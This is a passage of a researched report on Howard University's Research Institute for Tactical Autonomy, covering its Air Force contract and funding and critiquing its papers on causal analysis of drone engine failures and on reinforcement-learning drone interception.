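# The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's work on trustworthy autonomy and AI assurance

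## What RITA is and what it says it will research

The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) is a research center at Howard University in Washington, D.C. The Department of the Air Force sponsors it. RITA works on autonomous systems for the US military, which are drones, other machines and their software that carry out part of a mission without a person steering every step. Howard leads a consortium of nine historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), and the other eight are Jackson State, Tuskegee, Hampton, Bowie State, Norfolk State, Delaware State, Florida Memorial and Tougaloo College. One of RITA's three research areas is trust, which covers how to build autonomous systems that people can rely on and how to tell whether they can.

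RITA is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), a university research organization with a long-term Defense Department contract to maintain a particular technical capability. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is another. Federal law lets the department bypass ordinary competition to maintain such a capability, and in return the department gets researchers who know its problems well and can see its sensitive data. Joan Fuller, who then directed the Pentagon's office for these centers, explained the arrangement to prospective bidders in the U.S. Air Force's *Industry Day University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2022). Fuller said that basic research is not the main purpose of a UARC, and that a UARC has no guaranteed budget because sponsors pay for each piece of work out of their own appropriations.

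In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, Congress told the Defense Department to plan how HBCUs could compete better for federal research money. The Air Force, separately, wanted progress on autonomy. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for a HBCU led Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research* (2022) combined these aims in September 2022 and led to the creation of RITA. The laboratory (AFRL), which manages the contract, invited bids from HBCUs that already held at least an R2 rating, the second-highest research class in the Carnegie Classification of US universities. It received four bids, and on January 23, 2023 the Defense Department announced that it had chosen Howard. RITA became the 15th UARC, the first under the Air Force and the first led by an HBCU. The Air Force also hoped that one member of the consortium would reach R1, the top class,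 within five years. Howard did so in February 2025, according to RITA's review of that year, which is a real result for the university but has no bearing on whether autonomous systems are trustworthy.

Danda Rawat, a Howard professor of electrical engineering and computer science, was the founding executive director. He says he established and led the institute in his biography printed with *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024). Sonya Smith, a mechanical engineer at Howard, took over as interim director in December 2023 and accepted the permanent post in May 2024, according to RITA's *Dr. Sonya Smith is appointed as the Executive Director* (2024).

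### The contract and the money

When Howard University announced the award, it described a $90 million contract that would bring in $18 million a year. The $90 million is the most the Air Force may spend under the contract by January 31, 2028, and the $18 million looks like that ceiling divided by five. Under this type of contract, called indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity, the Air Force commits money only when it places a task order, a separately funded piece of work. It committed $2,967,271 with the first task order, according to the Pentagon notice reprinted in AFCEA's *Tactical Autonomy Research*. The Air Force had planned for $12 million a year, or $60 million in all, and the U.S. Space Force's *U.S. Air Force Selects Howard University for Science Research Partnership* gave the same annual figure at the time of the award.

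Actual commitments have been well below either number. HigherGov's *FA955023D0001*, an entry on a commercial site that republishes federal procurement records, lists task orders worth $27.4 million, of which $13.6 million, or 15 percent of the ceiling, has been obligated (legally committed). One sentence in the entry gives $27.4 million as the obligated amount, but that looks like a mistake, since the entry's table lists $13.6 million as the total obligated and the other $13.8 million as "funded backlog", and only $13.6 million comes to 15 percent of $90 million. The record was last modified on March 20, 2025. At $12 million a year, RITA would have had about $26 million by then, so obligations were roughly half of what was announced. The totals may be more recent, because the entry shows the ordering period as 62 percent complete, a point it reached only in March 2026. In that case, obligations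 were a little over a third of the plan. Howard University's *Building the UARC* nonetheless later said that the center was receiving $18 million annually.

About half of the $27.4 million is for a single order that pays for management, not research. HigherGov's *FA955023D0001-FA955023F0002* lists this order as running the full five years, worth up to $14.2 million and supporting an estimated 14 full-time staff. The Air Force had obligated $8.4 million of it by February 5, 2026. Bruce Jones, then Howard's vice president for research, said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center* that the order was for settling the organizational chart, hiring, and setting up finance, equipment and facilities. Some of this is the ordinary cost of starting an institution, but it leaves about $13 million in orders for everything else.

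Most of what that remainder pays for is undisclosed. RITA's *Capabilities brief* (2025) appears to report more than 25 active task order projects in the institute's second year, but this reading assumes that the five figures on the slide match its five labels in order. RITA confirms only one pairing in a full sentence, the "more than 55" associated laboratories and centers. The others would be 25 projects, 90 autonomy-related doctorates, 40,000 enrolled students and $155 million of research. The $155 million is the combined research of all the consortium's universities, so it does not measure RITA's own work. If the 25 is right, and if each project has its own order, the average project is worth about half a million dollars over its life.

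On its news pages, the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) names Anietie Andy of Howard as the lead on one task order project, and Gloria Washington, also of Howard, as a principal investigator whose interests include detecting deepfake voices. Neither entry gives a project title. The contract notice, the procurement entries and RITA's research page don't list the research orders with their titles, budgets and deliverables, so an outsider cannot check what the Air Force ordered against what it got. Some of the work may never be public. The Air Force's program manager, Tim Williams, raised the need for security clearances and secure rooms at the outset, and RITA lists classified research facilities in its brief.

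AFRL is involved in nearly every stage. Its directorates supply most of the research topics (Sprague, 2024, *AFRL chief scientists welcome HBCU partners to advance tactical autonomy*). Howard shows the topics to the consortium, members write proposals for the ones they want, and AFRL's technical contacts help decide which proposals go ahead. AFRL scientists also co-author some of the resulting papers. The advantage is that the researchers work on problems the Air Force really has. However, the research's customers, the people who help select it and some of its co-authors are colleagues, so favorable findings deserve the same outside checking as any in-house evaluation.

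### Tactical autonomy and the three focus areas

On its research page, the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) defines tactical autonomy as technology acting with the "delegated and bounded authority of humans" in support of a strategic vision. This means that a person has handed over some decisions and set limits on them. For instance, a commander might let a group of drones choose their own search routes inside a marked area but keep every decision about weapons. The Air Force's 2022 definition was narrower and tied the idea to short-term actions within a longer plan. RITA has dropped "short-term", so its definition would fit almost any military machine with some freedom to act.

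The definition is also in tension with RITA's objective of developing systems that need "minimal supervision from human operators" in complex and unpredictable settings. The less supervision a system has, the more it must stay within its bounds without human intervention, and the more evidence one needs in advance that it will.

RITA took its three focus areas from the Air Force's solicitation, where each addressed a reason the military had been slow to adopt autonomous systems.

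*Trust in mission autonomy* began with AFRL's complaint that widely used machine learning techniques are unpredictable and lack the mathematics to guarantee correct behavior, whereas military uses need predictable behavior and strong assurance. AFRL also raised machine ethics in the solicitation, on the assumption that machines might be capable of moral agency. RITA's own descriptions of this area omit both the demand for guarantees and the ethics. The research page refers instead to "trusted and shared understanding", and the brief to cross-domain trust at scale. A better shared understanding between operator and machine would be useful, but it is much easier to claim than a guarantee of correct behavior.

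*Collaboration between platforms* concerns machines that must work together, including new machines with old ones. RITA gives the example of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. One difficulty is getting the systems to exchange messages at all. Another is making sure a group that behaves well in testing still does so when its members or surroundings change.

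Research on *human-machine teaming* starts from the observation that an unreliable machine needs a lot of monitoring, which takes up the operator's attention and cancels much of the machine's benefit. The Air Force wanted flexible roles, with the machine acting as subordinate, peer or even supervisor. RITA also aims to calibrate trust, so that people rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants.

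Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, is prominent in the papers on interception and wargames but is not a focus area. This is consistent because the focus areas are problems, while reinforcement learning is a technique. But a paper on training an agent to win a game is not about trust just because the institute says it studies trust.

In the capabilities brief RITA names the research products it is particularly interested in delivering:

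- AI models that can be updated
- tactical or real-time trust estimates
- better awareness of the situation across air, space, cyberspace, ground and sea
- lower mental workload for operators
- force protection
- cyber defense
- help with logistics
- automated maneuver and mobility
- autonomous agents that can work together, combine and adapt

Most of these are areas of application, and it is hard to say what would count as having delivered "force protection". The first two are concrete enough to test. A real-time trust estimate would presumably show how far to rely on a system at a given moment, and would drop if, say, a sensor started to fail. RITA does not specify what scale the estimate would use, or whether it would track the operator's confidence or the machine's actual chance of being right. The difference matters because an estimate could accurately measure an operator's confidence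 in a machine that is about to crash.

Updating a model keeps it from becoming outdated as conditions change, but the tests that supported the old version do not automatically support the new one. In the same brief, RITA also offers testing and evaluation as a service, which frequent updates would make a recurring job.

### What trust, reliability, explainability and assurance mean

These four words often appear together and are easy to confuse. *Reliability* is the simplest: a system is reliable if it consistently does its job in the conditions it will meet. Anaiya Reliford, a senior research scientist at RITA, says in the institute's *RITA Reflections* interview series that a system developed only in ideal conditions gives no grounds for confidence in harder ones, so engineers have to train and evaluate it across many environments.

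*Explainability* is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. It differs from reliability, since a drone's fault detector might be right 99 times in 100 with no explanation of its output, or wrong half the time despite fluent explanations. Explanations are useful when they help an operator catch wrong answers, which needs to be tested in experiments with operators.

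*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions of use. The conditions matter a lot. For example, a hundred clean landings in calm air are good evidence that an aircraft can land in calm air, but little evidence that it can land in icy conditions.

*Trustworthiness* is the property of deserving reliance, whereas *trust* is an attitude that people have. The Air Force conflated the two in its 2022 slides. It described operators as trusting a system when they have formed a mental picture of what it will do, it behaves accordingly, and they are willing to be vulnerable to its actions. Better engineering could bring this about, but a persuasive interface could also produce at least the willingness.

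RITA's staff value trust partly because without it nobody will use the product. Shannon Arnold, another senior research scientist, says in the institute's *RITA Reflections* series that military leaders will not deploy technology they find threatening, and that the country does not make large investments in systems so that they can sit unused. Arnold's definition of "trustworthy" covers responsible, effective and efficient use, as well as getting the capability to the people who need it. It also includes safety. Arnold wants a human in the loop who can intervene, and worries about fratricide and about systems that corrupt themselves. However, the harms Arnold mentions all fall on the operator's own side. Mission success and safety overlap, since a drone that crashes fails at both, but they can also conflict, for example when a cautious system would abort and a successful one would continue.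 A study that measures only how often the mission succeeds cannot show how a system handles those cases.

### The 2026 symposium and the publication list

RITA held its largest public event so far on April 7–9, 2026 in Burlingame, California, as part of the spring symposium series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Atul Rawal of RITA was the lead organizer and Simon Khan of AFRL the co-organizer. In the event's program, *Advances in AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy*, they acknowledged a persistent gap between the powerful algorithms AI research has produced in simulation and the laboratory and systems that work in the field. They wanted to identify the real-world constraints behind the gap, promote open datasets and shared benchmarks, and define "ethical, explainability, and assurance frameworks" for tactical autonomy.

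The program had 30 papers in six technical sessions. One session was devoted to causal reasoning and included Rawal's paper on drone faults. The session on trustworthy, explainable and evaluated AI included the interception and wargame papers as well as work on evaluating language models. Other papers were not about combat, including one on robots that repair furniture and another on packing objects into 3D printers. Nathaniel Bastian of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA gave a keynote on the need for operational red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's later report, *Advances in AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy* (2026), describes the discussions and partnerships but mentions no dataset, benchmark or assurance framework that came out of them.

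RITA's own publication list is much shorter than the symposium program, with eight entries as of April 2026 (five papers and three conference presentations). Three of the papers, all by Rawal and N. Ahmed at RITA's headquarters, apply causal learning and explainable AI to trustworthy autonomy, and RITA listed all three as forthcoming. A fourth, by Ronald Langrin and Jeremy Blackstone of Howard, is about a network gateway for drones.

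The remaining four are about the brain. Researchers at Delaware State published a numerical method for solving equations step by step and applied it to the Wilson–Cowan equations, which model how populations of nerve cells excite and inhibit one another. They also presented a comparison of brain waves in people listening to music tuned to 432 and to 440 hertz. A group at Tougaloo College gave two presentations on classifying electrical recordings of the brain in Parkinson's disease. None of the titles mentions using brain signals to measure a drone operator's workload, which would be one possible link to autonomy. The work is probably on the list because the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy counts biomedical and health informatics among its fields of expertise, and because the contract is also meant to build up research and train students at the member universities. A student's first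 conference talk on Parkinson's disease is a good result for that purpose, but it provides no evidence about trustworthy military autonomy, and the same is true of half the list.

No paper on reinforcement learning is on the list, and none on testing AI for operators. Work on both was in the symposium program, which raises the question of what makes a paper RITA's. There are three kinds of link:

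- **RITA's own staff wrote it.** Rawal's causal papers are the clear case, and they are the best guide to what the institute itself thinks trustworthiness requires.
- **The Air Force contract paid for it.** Here the authors are usually professors and students at the consortium's universities. The surest sign is an acknowledgement that cites the contract, number FA9550-23-D-0001. A consortium address is weaker evidence, since professors have other grants.
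- **The authors only presented it at the symposium.** RITA helped to give the work an audience, and may have had no other part in it.

A paper can have more than one of these links. Reliford and Smith, both of RITA, co-wrote a symposium paper on how machines with limited resources can redistribute tasks. Their co-authors include Andy, who leads a task order project, and Doron Reid, a doctoral student whom RITA funds. The symposium program gives names and titles but not funding sources, so for most of the 30 papers, only the acknowledgements can show whether the contract funded the work.

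## Finding the causes of drone faults from flight data

*Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a six-page paper on engine failure in drones, is the clearest statement of how RITA's own staff approach explainability. Its sole author, Atul Rawal of RITA, was also the lead organizer of the April 2026 symposium where the paper appeared, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than usual. The proceedings came out on May 18, which may be why the paper is missing from RITA's April publication list.

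### The case for looking beyond correlation

Most drone fault detectors learn from past flights which patterns in the telemetry (the sensor readings and commands a drone records) tend to accompany a fault. Such a detector might raise an alarm when airspeed and altitude fall together, without indicating whether the cause is a dead engine, a stuck elevator or a gust of wind. Rawal argues that operators therefore cannot judge the alarm and maintenance crews cannot fix the root cause. Rawal also expects these detectors to miss kinds of failure absent from their training data, which is a serious problem if an enemy is causing the failure.

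The complaint about missing explanations is somewhat overstated. In *ALFA*, the paper that introduced the flight data Rawal uses, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) note that a system trained on examples of each fault type can identify those types precisely. A detector based purely on correlation can therefore report "left aileron stuck", which is probably most of what an operator wants to know mid-flight. Keipour and colleagues agree with Rawal that such systems struggle with new faults, but researchers would also have to show that a causal method can handle them.

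Rawal's alternative relies on a hierarchy of three kinds of question, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association** is about what tends to occur with what. If a drone's airspeed has just dropped, how likely is it that the engine has failed? Enough past data will answer this.
- **Intervention** is about what would happen if someone changed something. If the autopilot opens the throttle, will airspeed recover? Past data can mislead here. Autopilots open the throttle when a drone is already slow, so in the records a high throttle may go with a low airspeed.
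- **Counterfactual** questions are about a particular event that has already happened. This drone lost its engine and sank 20 meters. Would it have held its altitude if the engine had kept running?

In *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) define cause in a way that fits the middle level. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to different values changes the probabilities of the second. Correlation has no direction, and two variables can be correlated when neither affects the other. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because wealth increases both. Wealth is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things look directly connected.

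An experiment can distinguish between these possibilities, but crashing drones is expensive. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from existing data which variables influence which others. The result is usually a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

### How Rawal built the graph

The data come from ALFA, the AirLab Failure and Anomaly dataset, which according to *UAV-SEAD* (2026) is the drone anomaly dataset that researchers use most. Keipour and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded it at an airport near Pittsburgh with a modified model airplane that had a two-meter wingspan and one electric engine. The processed data cover 47 autonomous flights. In 23 of them the engine loses all power, in 14 one or more control surfaces stick, and in 10 nothing goes wrong. (The paper's abstract counts 24 control-surface scenarios, but that figure only works if it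 includes the 10 flights without a fault.)

Rawal used one of the 23 engine-failure flights. ALFA stores each type of reading in its own file, so Rawal merged the files by matching each reading to the nearest one in time, then dropped rows with missing values. Rawal labeled every row before the failure "nominal" and every row after it "post failure", then chose 18 variables, including throttle, airspeed, pitch, altitude, rotation rates and the failure label.

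Rawal next used the PC algorithm, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, which for 18 variables makes 153 connections, or edges. It then removes an edge if the two variables are uncorrelated, or if their correlation disappears after accounting for some of the other variables. Rawal limited how many variables the algorithm could account for at once, but does not give the limit.

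A small example shows how one of these tests works. The numbers are invented and do not come from Rawal's paper. Suppose that the correlation between throttle and airspeed is 0.8, between airspeed and altitude 0.7, and between throttle and altitude 0.56. If throttle is related to altitude only by way of airspeed, then the throttle–altitude correlation should equal the product of the other two, and 0.8 × 0.7 is exactly 0.56. The *partial correlation* measures what is left between throttle ($T$) and altitude ($A$) after accounting for airspeed ($S$):

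$$r_{TA\cdot S}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TS}\,r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TS}^2)(1-r_{SA}^2)}}=\frac{0.56-0.56}{\sqrt{0.36\times 0.51}}=0$$

Nothing is left, so the algorithm removes the edge between throttle and altitude.

Now suppose that the throttle–altitude correlation is 0.70 instead of 0.56. The partial correlation becomes 0.14/0.43, or about 0.33. Chance alone might produce a value like that in a small sample, and Fisher's Z test checks whether this is plausible. It converts the partial correlation $r$ to a scale on which random error has a known size, and then multiplies by a factor that grows with the number of samples $n$ and shrinks slightly with the number $k$ of variables accounted for:

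$$\sqrt{n-k-3}\;\times\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

With 100 independent samples and one variable accounted for, the test statistic is 9.8 × 0.34, or about 3.3. This is above 1.96, the cutoff at the 0.05 level Rawal used, so this edge would stay.

The tests show which variables have an edge between them, but often not the edge's direction. In the example, a partial correlation of zero fits three graphs equally well: a chain from throttle through airspeed to altitude, the reverse chain, and a graph in which airspeed drives both throttle and altitude. The algorithm can work out some directions from variables that have two otherwise unrelated causes. Rawal used knowledge of flight dynamics for the rest, and left any edges "violating known physical laws" out of the final picture.

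That last step is reasonable, since a drone's pitch does not determine the wind. But Rawal does not publish the unpruned graph or list the removed edges, so readers cannot tell how much of the final graph came from the data and how much from Rawal. The graph's agreement with physics is also poor evidence that the method works, because Rawal had removed the edges that contradicted it.

### The graph and its two pathways

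In the finished graph, Rawal identifies two main routes to engine failure. One runs from throttle through thrust, airspeed, lift and altitude, in that order, to engine failure. The other runs through a single "roll/yaw stability" variable, which combines the drone's roll and yaw angles with its rotation and acceleration readings and leads directly to engine failure. No arrows leave engine failure. Rawal takes this to mean that failure is often the end of a gradual decline, and that a drone could fail through lost stability even while its propulsion still works. An operator could then watch which route is deteriorating and step in early.

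Rawal acknowledges several limits. The algorithm assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones, but wind, worn actuators, software timing and drifting sensors could do so. It also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that causal effects show up as correlations and do not cancel out. Some arrows could be reversed and still fit the data. Several variables are rough approximations, and merging the files could hide fast changes or feedback loops. The results come from one failure on one type of aircraft. Rawal therefore calls the graph "a plausible causal explanation" and recommends more flights, along with checks by experiment or simulation.

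These admissions are fair, but the conclusion doesn't reflect them. Rawal writes there that the approach enables early identification of the subsystem "causally responsible for rising failure risk". The admissions also omit the most serious problem.

### The experimenters caused the failure

Keipour and colleagues turned off the engine in the ALFA flights; low altitude or instability did not cause the failure. They had added a setting called *DisableEngine* to the autopilot software, and they activated it from the ground during autonomous flight. When the safety pilot took over, the engine worked normally again. Rawal even describes the flight as containing "a controlled engine failure".

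The real order of events is therefore nearly the reverse of the order in the graph. Someone sent a command, the engine stopped, and then the plane lost thrust, airspeed and altitude. By Ganguly and colleagues' definition, altitude is a cause of the failure only if setting it to a different value would have changed the chance of failure. This could be true if the team waited until the plane was high enough to recover before cutting the engine, but the arrow would then represent the team's caution and wouldn't help explain why engines fail.

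The error is especially unfortunate because switching off an engine is an intervention, which flight records usually lack. When an experimenter sets a variable from outside, the correct graph has no arrows into that variable from its usual causes. Engine failure should therefore have been a starting point, with arrows leading to thrust, airspeed and altitude, but Rawal treated the data as purely observational and made engine failure the end point. The timestamps could have exposed the mistake, since effects do not come before their causes, but the standard PC algorithm ignores the order of the rows.

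The "engine failure" variable in the analysis comes directly from ALFA's engine status signal, which records when the engine was off. This makes it hard to defend the graph by reading "engine failure" loosely as the loss of the aircraft, although low altitude and instability do contribute to crashes and Rawal writes at one point of "engine failure or mission termination".

The failures were sudden by design, which also undermines the claim about early warning, because the telemetry had no gradual decline to detect. Keipour and colleagues list gradual errors among the faults missing from the dataset. A study of early warning would need different data, such as flights with an engine that is slowly wearing out.

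### Connections that come from the formulas

ALFA has no direct measurements of thrust, lift or overall stability, so Rawal calculated stand-ins for them. The stand-in for lift is airspeed squared times the sine of the pitch angle, and the one for thrust is half the throttle command plus half the commanded airspeed. For stability, Rawal combined the roll, yaw, rotation and acceleration readings into an index.

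Rawal built the graph's connections from throttle to thrust and from airspeed to lift into the formulas. These two of the five arrows in the main chain are therefore true by definition. A third, from altitude to engine failure, conflicts with how the failure happened. In the other pathway, the arrows from the individual sensors to the stability variable are also true by definition.

Exact formulas also cause problems for the algorithm. Once it accounts for throttle and commanded airspeed, the thrust variable has no variation left, so the partial correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero. Rounding or small amounts of noise usually prevent this in software, but the resulting number means very little.

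The thrust formula has another weakness, which affects what may be Rawal's best idea. Rawal writes that causal learning "separates intent from capability". If the throttle command is high and the drone is still slowing down, the engine is not delivering the power the autopilot is commanding. That would be a useful diagnosis, and an engineer could build it from known physics without causal discovery. But Rawal's thrust variable is calculated from two commands. When the engine fails, the variable can stay high, or even rise as the autopilot commands more power, while the actual thrust is zero.

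The autopilot, which controlled every processed ALFA flight, also complicates the other arrows. It adjusts the throttle in response to airspeed, and the throttle in turn changes airspeed, but the PC algorithm doesn't allow such loops. A good autopilot can also hold airspeed so steady that throttle and airspeed look almost unrelated, just as a good thermostat hides a furnace's effect on room temperature. This is a well-known way for the faithfulness assumption to fail.

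### One failure is a very small sample

Fisher's Z test assumes independent samples, but telemetry readings are not independent. ALFA's faster signals arrive 20 to 25 times a second, so 100 readings cover only four or five seconds, during which a plane's altitude barely changes. If the 100 readings in the invented example contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the test statistic would fall from 3.3 to about 1.4, below the cutoff, and the algorithm would remove an edge it had kept.

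This problem is worse over a whole flight. The 23 engine-failure flights in Keipour and colleagues' dataset average about 99 seconds before the failure and 16 seconds after it. At 20 readings a second, that gives about 2,300 rows, and if the test treats them as independent, a partial correlation of only 0.04 is enough to keep an edge. Rawal does not report the number of rows or any correction for this. The test also assumes roughly linear relationships between continuous variables that follow a bell curve, but the failure label is either 0 or 1.

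For explaining the failure, the sample size is effectively one. The label changes once, from 0 to 1, so anything else that differs between the earlier and later parts of the flight will correlate with it. If the plane happened to be turning during its last 16 seconds, roll and yaw would appear connected to engine failure, and this could fully explain the stability pathway. It can't be checked with one flight, but the other 22 engine failures and the 10 flights with no fault would have helped.

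Other researchers have used far more of the dataset. *TGTV* (2026), which describes a fault detector that also shows which signals led to an alarm, used 46 of the 47 flights for training and evaluation, divided into overlapping four-second windows. Attributing an alarm to particular signals does not identify its cause, but the use of 46 flights shows that a larger test was feasible.

### No test of detection or of operators

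Rawal does not report detecting any faults, although the paper's title includes the words "fault and anomaly detection". The algorithm received the failure label as one of its inputs, and that label is what a detector is supposed to produce. Keipour and colleagues had proposed standard measures for work on ALFA: the average and longest delay before detection, overall accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of faults that set off an alarm). Rawal reports none of these and does not compare the method with an ordinary detector.

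The paper also does not test diagnosis, the method's main claimed benefit. A simple test, using the fault labels in ALFA, would be to build the graph from some flights and check whether it can distinguish engine failures from stuck ailerons in other flights.

No operators took part in the study, so its argument about trust is untested. Rawal says that commanders need explanations to rely on a system to the right degree, which is also an aim of RITA's trust research. A graph of causes could plausibly help, but a clear and physically sensible one could also make an operator more confident in a wrong diagnosis. An operator who believed the graph in this study might respond to a dead engine by trying to stabilize the plane's roll.

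This is a lot of criticism for a six-page paper that Rawal calls preliminary and a "simple proof-of-concept". The paper shows that a causal discovery algorithm, with some expert editing, can produce a readable graph from telemetry, but it gives no reason yet to think the graph is correct.

### Rawal's earlier and later papers

Rawal worked on causal learning and explainable AI before applying them to drone faults. Rawal, Raglin and colleagues estimated average treatment effects, meaning how much an outcome changes on average when one variable changes, in *Robust, fair, and trustworthy artificial reasoning systems via quantitative causal learning* (2023). They compared the variables with large effects to the ones that explainable-AI tools ranked as most relevant to a model's predictions. An abstract on SPIE's author page for Rawal, probably from the companion paper *Explainability and causality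 for robust, fair, and trustworthy artificial reasoning* (2023) at the same conference, describes a similar comparison using causal graphs. Another abstract on that page extends the idea to images.

Danda Rawat, RITA's founding director, co-authored the 2023 papers, but they came out less than five months after the Pentagon selected Howard and their abstracts do not mention RITA's contract, so they are better read as background than as the institute's output. They also help explain what went wrong later. Rawal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that explanations are hard to check when nobody knows the true causes, and they proposed validating causal methods and explainable AI against each other. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence that they are right, since both could be wrong in the same way. The true cause is known in ALFA, so Rawal could have checked the graph against it directly.

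The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy listed three papers by Rawal and Ahmed as forthcoming, which continue this line of work. Judging by the titles, one is about tactical autonomy in general, another about situational awareness in drones, and the third proposes a "causal explainability framework" for missions.

It is unclear whether any of the three papers has been published. The general paper was due in the proceedings of HCI International, a conference on human-computer interaction. HCI International lists five volumes under the editors that RITA names, but not their chapters. The situational awareness paper was for CogSIMA, an IEEE conference held in March. Its proceedings include *A Perceptually Aligned OODA-Centric XAI Framework for Improved Situational Awareness* (Wright and Menon, 2026), but that does not confirm that they include Rawal and Ahmed's paper. The framework paper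 was for an SPIE conference on AI assurance, which SoS-VO's *Assurance and Security for AI-enabled Systems 2026* announced for April 26–30, with manuscripts due on April 8. Until their texts are public, the three papers provide no results to support RITA's case for causal explanation.

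## Reinforcement learning for interception and team wargames

Two papers at RITA's 2026 symposium use reinforcement learning to train simulated drones, one to chase intruders and the other to play capture the flag in teams. Both were in the session on trustworthy AI, but neither tries to explain failures the way Rawal did with flight data. Their main claim is that trained drones win more often than drones that follow fixed rules. This would be evidence of reliability if the two kinds of drone competed on equal terms.

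Akinmolayan, Josyula and Casbeer (2026) studied pursuit in *Adaptive Interception in Dynamic Domains*. Akinmolayan and Josyula are at Bowie State, a member of the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) consortium, and Casbeer is at AFRL. They cite RITA's Air Force contract in their acknowledgements, so the contract paid for this consortium research. RITA's *Advanced Control and Intelligent Systems* (2026), a capabilities page, lists the paper under research meant to "support safer, more reliable autonomous operations for the warfighter".

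### How the drones learn

A reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions. In both papers the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

Both papers use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method from 2017. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. This difference is the action's advantage, $A$. It then makes the better actions more likely, but a large change based on one batch can ruin a policy that was working, so PPO limits the change. If $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes the average of

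$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" means that values of $r$ outside the range count as the nearest end of it. Suppose that a drone turned sharply left 10 percent of the time, that the turn worked better than expected, and that $\epsilon$ is 0.2. PPO then gains nothing by raising the probability above 12 percent until the drone has collected new experience.

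Learning is harder with several agents, because each agent's surroundings include others that are also learning. A pursuer might learn to catch evaders that flee left, but the evaders might then start fleeing right. *Self-play* uses this by training opponents against each other, so that each faces a stronger opponent as both improve. Strictly, the term means training an agent against copies of itself, but Akinmolayan and colleagues use it for separate pursuer and evader policies that take turns learning.

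### Mixing geometry with a learned heading

In the simpler of the two scenarios, an evader starts inside a circular arena and tries to reach a goal or escape across the boundary. When a sensor detects the evader, a single pursuer launches and tries to catch it first.

The classical pursuer works out where it would meet the evader if the evader kept a straight course at constant speed, and heads for that point. This is cheap to compute and works well on a steady target, but less well on one that keeps turning. The hybrid pursuer blends the classical heading with one from a neural network:

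$$\vec{u}_{\text{hybrid}}=\omega\,\hat{u}_{\text{classic}}+(1-\omega)\,\hat{u}_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $\hat{u}_{\text{classic}}$ and $\hat{u}_{\text{RL}}$ are arrows of equal length along the two headings, and $\omega$ is the weight on the classical one. If the classical heading is north and the network's is east, the drone flies about 14 degrees east of north when $\omega$ is 0.8 and about 76 degrees east of north when $\omega$ is 0.2. Akinmolayan and colleagues start $\omega$ near 1 and lower it during training. This is sensible because an untrained network steers more or less at random, and the classical heading gives it something reasonable to improve on.

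They also made the task harder in stages, a technique called curriculum learning. The evader first flew a direct path at 70 percent of the pursuer's speed, then at 90 percent. In the last stage it flew at 110 percent and left the arena at random points.

### The hybrid pursuer was two and a half times as fast

The hybrid pursuer caught the evader in 94 percent of 100 test episodes, and the classical pursuer caught it in 24 percent of another 100. Akinmolayan and colleagues present this as a nearly fourfold improvement from the hybrid approach. However, the hybrid pursuer flew at 10 meters per second and the classical one at 4 meters per second. The researchers give both speeds when describing the experiment but do not mention them when interpreting the result.

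A simple case shows how much speed matters by itself. Assume that both craft keep a constant speed and can point in any direction at once, as in the basic pursuit model in *Basic Engagement Zones* (2023). The evader is 6 meters away and moves sideways at 3 meters per second. After $t$ seconds it has moved $3t$ meters, and a pursuer with speed $s$ has covered $st$ meters. If the pursuer chose the ideal heading, the two meet when

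$$(st)^2=6^2+(3t)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{6}{\sqrt{s^2-9}}$$

At 4 meters per second the interception takes 2.27 seconds, and at 10 it takes 0.63, less than a third of the time, with the same method and no learning. In the experiment, the median capture took 1.8 seconds for the hybrid pursuer and 5.0 for the classical one. Speed alone could account for all of this 2.8-fold difference.

The mismatch also made the hybrid's test very easy, easier than the first stage of its own training. The evaders flew at 1 to 5 meters per second and averaged 3.23, so even the fastest had only half the hybrid's speed. But the average evader flew at 81 percent of the classical pursuer's speed, and some could outrun it.

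The classical pursuer had other handicaps. It assumed that every evader flew at 2.5 meters per second, so in the example above it would aim 39 degrees ahead of the evader instead of the necessary 49. Akinmolayan and colleagues' formula for the intercept time is also not ideal. It gives the moment when the two craft would be closest if both kept their present courses. For a 4-meter-per-second pursuer that starts out pointed at the evader in the example, the formula gives 0.96 seconds instead of 2.27, so the pursuer would not aim far enough ahead of the evader. Recalculating at every step would mostly fix this, but it is unclear whether the classical pursuer did so.

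A fair test would run both pursuers at the same speed and give them both the evader's actual velocity. It would also include a pursuer that uses only the network, to show whether the blend is better than learning alone. The hybrid might well do better in such a test, but the 94 and 24 percent figures are not evidence that it would.

### Four defenders against three intruders

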